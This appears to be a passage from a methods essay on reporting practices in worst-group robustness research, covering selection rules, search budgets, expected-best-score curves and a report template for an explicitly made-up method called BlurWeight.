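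The 2021 claim therefore depended heavily on a poorly tuned ERM baseline, but the reruns probably understate JTT's performance somewhat. Any rerun of a published method should include the published settings as one of its trials. This requires only one more run and would have settled part of this question.

### Ten things to report

Each practice in this table guards against an error that has already affected a published comparison or could easily do so.

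| What to report | Who proposed or used it | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels used at each stage | *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* marks their use in training and in tuning for each method | A method that needs labels for tuning passes as label-free |
| Selection rule | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, for domain generalization | A difference between rules passes for a difference between methods |
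| Search space and number of trials | Dodge and colleagues | The search leaves out settings that a method needs |
| Baselines tuned with the same budget | Idrissi and colleagues | Gains from tuning count as gains from the method |
| Accuracy of every group, with intervals | Sutariya and Petersen provide software for the intervals | Noise looks like progress, or a loss in another group goes unnoticed |
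| Number of seeds and spread of results | Idrissi and colleagues ran every setting five times | One lucky run decides the ranking |
| Dataset version | Jo and colleagues gave results for original and corrected Waterbirds labels | Scores on different data share a column |
| Pretrained network | Izmailov and colleagues compared many | The method gets credit for better features |
| Compute | Dodge and colleagues | Readers can't tell whether they could afford the method |
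| Results under a second selection rule | Liu and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues | A gain that needs validation labels looks general |

The entry on group labels should include the number of examples that needed them, because the full validation set may not be necessary. Liu and colleagues repeated JTT's tuning with fewer labelled images. On CelebA, WGA was 82.2% with 993 images, a twentieth of the validation set, and 81.1% with the full set. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the validation set was enough (86.9%), but WGA fell to 76.0% with a twentieth, or about 60 images.

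The selection rule needs the most precise description. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) covers a neighbouring field, where researchers adapt a model to new, unlabelled data. It reports that the published code for different methods used very different validation criteria, so their results were not comparable. Many had used the true test labels to choose their models. The choice of criterion also had a large effect on the results compared with the choice of method.

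Papers need to mark scores they copy from earlier work and cite the source. Liu and colleagues took three of their four group DRO scores from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper and said so in an appendix. Those three scores included an adjustment that favours small groups, which Liu and colleagues did not use in their own CivilComments run. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* marks copied scores with a different symbol for each of three source papers, which takes almost no space.

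### Performance as a function of the search budget

A single score per method doesn't show how many trials the search took. Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best validation score from n random trials, for every n up to the number run. The calculation uses scores the search has already produced, so it needs no new training.

Suppose a search ran N trials, and v(i) is the i-th lowest validation score. Then the estimate for a budget of n trials is

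Σ v(i) × [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ ]

The term in brackets is the probability that v(i) is the highest of n scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the N. For five trials with validation WGAs of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 84, the expected best score is 73.8 when n = 1, 78.4 when n = 2 and 82.2 when n = 5.

The last figure is lower than 84, the best score from the five trials, because drawing with replacement can miss the best trial. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the estimator is biased and show that it tends to be too low. They also derive an unbiased alternative. One way to avoid the bias is to take the highest score in every possible set of n different trials and average them, which gives 79.6 for two trials and 84 for five.

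The resulting curves can cross. In one experiment by Dodge and colleagues, on classifying the sentiment of sentences, logistic regression beat a neural network for budgets of fewer than 10 trials but did worse for larger ones. They also estimated how many trials four published models would need to match their reported accuracies. A simple word-overlap baseline needed 2, and the model that the original paper proposed needed 20. A well-known question-answering model needed 55 trials, or 18 days on a GPU, although its paper reported no search.

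The curve assumes random search, so it does not apply to settings that someone adjusted by hand after looking at earlier results. It also uses validation scores, and when groups are small, the best of many validation scores overestimates worst-group accuracy. The curve can show how much searching a method needs, but accuracy should still be compared on the test set.

Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing against their list, and none reported everything on it. Most papers described their data splits (92%) and gave at least some of the best hyperparameters (74%), but few gave the number of trials (10%) or the search ranges (8%).

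### A report template, filled in

BlurWeight, the method below, and all its results are made up. It trains a first model, blurs the training images, and then trains again with more weight on the images whose predicted class changed when blurred. The dataset is CelebA, with its real group sizes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Higher WGA than class balancing for users who have group labels in validation |
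| Group labels in training | None |
| Group labels in validation | All 19,867 images, for hyperparameters and stopping point; no weights fitted on them |
| Group labels behind default settings | None; ranges fixed before the first run |
| Dataset | CelebA, blond or not, official split, original labels; group counts checked in the files |
| Pretrained network | ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k, the same for every method; no augmentation |
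| Baselines | ERM, class subsampling (SUBY), class reweighting (RWY), all rerun |
| Search space | Learning rate 0.00001 to 0.001, weight decay 0.0001 to 1, batch size 8 to 128; for BlurWeight also blur radius 1 to 10 and weight 1 to 100 |
| Search budget | 50 random settings per method, one seed each |
| Selection rule | Highest validation WGA over all settings and epochs |
| Expected best validation WGA after 5, 16 and 50 trials | BlurWeight 72, 81, 89; class reweighting 79, 84, 86 |
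| Final runs | Best setting of each method, 10 new seeds |
| Test WGA | ERM 78.3, class subsampling 80.1, class reweighting 81.6, BlurWeight 85.0 |
| Difference from best baseline | +3.4 points, 95% interval 0.3 to 6.5, paired bootstrap over images and seeds |
| Second selection rule (worst-class accuracy) | BlurWeight 72.9, class reweighting 74.1; difference −1.2, interval −5.0 to 2.6 |
| Ablation | BlurWeight with its weights shuffled within each class, tuned separately: 82.1 |
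| Compute | 1,205 GPU-hours in total: BlurWeight 385, ablation 330, ERM 210, class reweighting 210, class subsampling 70 |
| Released files | Code, validation scores of every trial, test predictions of every final run |

The accuracies of all groups go in a second table, with 95% intervals that cover both images and seeds:

| Test group or metric | ERM | Class reweighting | BlurWeight |
|---|---|---|---|
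| Not blond, female (9,767 images) | 94.5 ± 0.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 91.6 ± 0.8 |
| Not blond, male (7,535) | 97.6 ± 0.5 | 95.8 ± 0.6 | 95.2 ± 0.7 |
| Blond, female (2,480) | 90.3 ± 1.4 | 92.6 ± 1.2 | 93.0 ± 1.2 |
| Blond, male (180) | 78.3 ± 5.9 | 81.6 ± 5.5 | 85.0 ± 5.0 |
| Average, weighted by training shares | 95.1 | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| Precision for "blond" | 76.8 | 69.8 | 67.5 |

These results support the claim that BlurWeight beats class reweighting, but only for someone who has a group-labelled validation set and can run more than 16 trials. With fewer trials, or without group labels, class reweighting is the safer choice. BlurWeight also mislabels more non-blond people as blond. If the only baseline had been an ERM score of 62.6% copied from Yang and colleagues, the same model would have appeared to gain 22 points.

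### The cost for small laboratories

One objection is that few groups have enough compute for this. Idrissi and colleagues ran 50 settings with five seeds each, or 250 runs, for every method on every dataset. A university group with a few GPUs could not do that for four baselines on several datasets, so if reviewers required it, only large companies could publish in the field.

Reporting most of the missing information would take no extra compute, though. The search ranges, number of trials, selection rule and accuracy of every group are already in the logs, so a shortage of GPUs doesn't explain why 92% of the surveyed papers left out their search ranges.

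The comparison can also use far fewer runs. Trying 50 settings once and repeating only the best one with 10 seeds takes 60 runs instead of 250, as in the template, but makes the choice of setting noisier. Yang and colleagues used 19 runs per method and dataset, but only three of these were final runs, too few to measure ERM's WGA on Waterbirds with any precision. A small laboratory does better to properly test one or two datasets that fit its claim than to cover six with three seeds each.

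Sharing results would help more than any reporting rule. If a well-funded team publishes the validation scores of all its trials and the test predictions of its final models, other teams can draw budget curves and run paired tests against its baselines without retraining them. This works only if those teams use the same data version and pretrained network.

Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that giving each method the same number of trials does not guarantee a fair comparison. One trial may take much longer than another, and years of experience have already narrowed the sensible search ranges for popular methods. They doubt that any simple procedure makes a comparison fair and ask researchers to report what they did. That asks too little of researchers who claim a gain, since they can at least give the baseline as many trials as their own method.

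### Is one selection rule for all methods fair?

Some methods include their own selection rule. GEORGE, one of the methods that Garg and colleagues compare, clusters a first model's features, treats the clusters as groups for group DRO, and picks the stopping point with the highest worst-cluster validation accuracy. It never uses true group labels, so selecting it by validation WGA would give it information it was designed to do without, and its score would no longer show how well it works in practice. Using average accuracy instead would remove part of the method.

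The opposite policy, letting every method use the model-selection rule its inventors prefer, causes worse problems. Garg and colleagues tune JTT by validation WGA, so comparing it with GEORGE mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of thousands of group labels.

A better policy is to let all methods in one column of a results table, including the baselines, use the same labels in whatever way works best for each. If GEORGE selects models by worst-cluster accuracy, ERM and class reweighting should also have a run selected by worst-cluster accuracy on GEORGE's clusters. This requires no new training, only re-evaluating the existing models' validation predictions. If ERM improves as much as GEORGE does, the useful part of GEORGE is its selection rule, which anyone can use with a simpler training procedure.

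This policy still favours some methods over others. Selecting by validation WGA favours methods whose results vary widely between epochs, because it can pick out a brief peak. Selecting by worst-class accuracy tends to exclude models that give up some accuracy on a whole class to improve on a small group within it. No single rule is neutral between methods, so the template requires two. When the two rules produce different winners, the paper should state the rule wherever it names a winner, including in the abstract.
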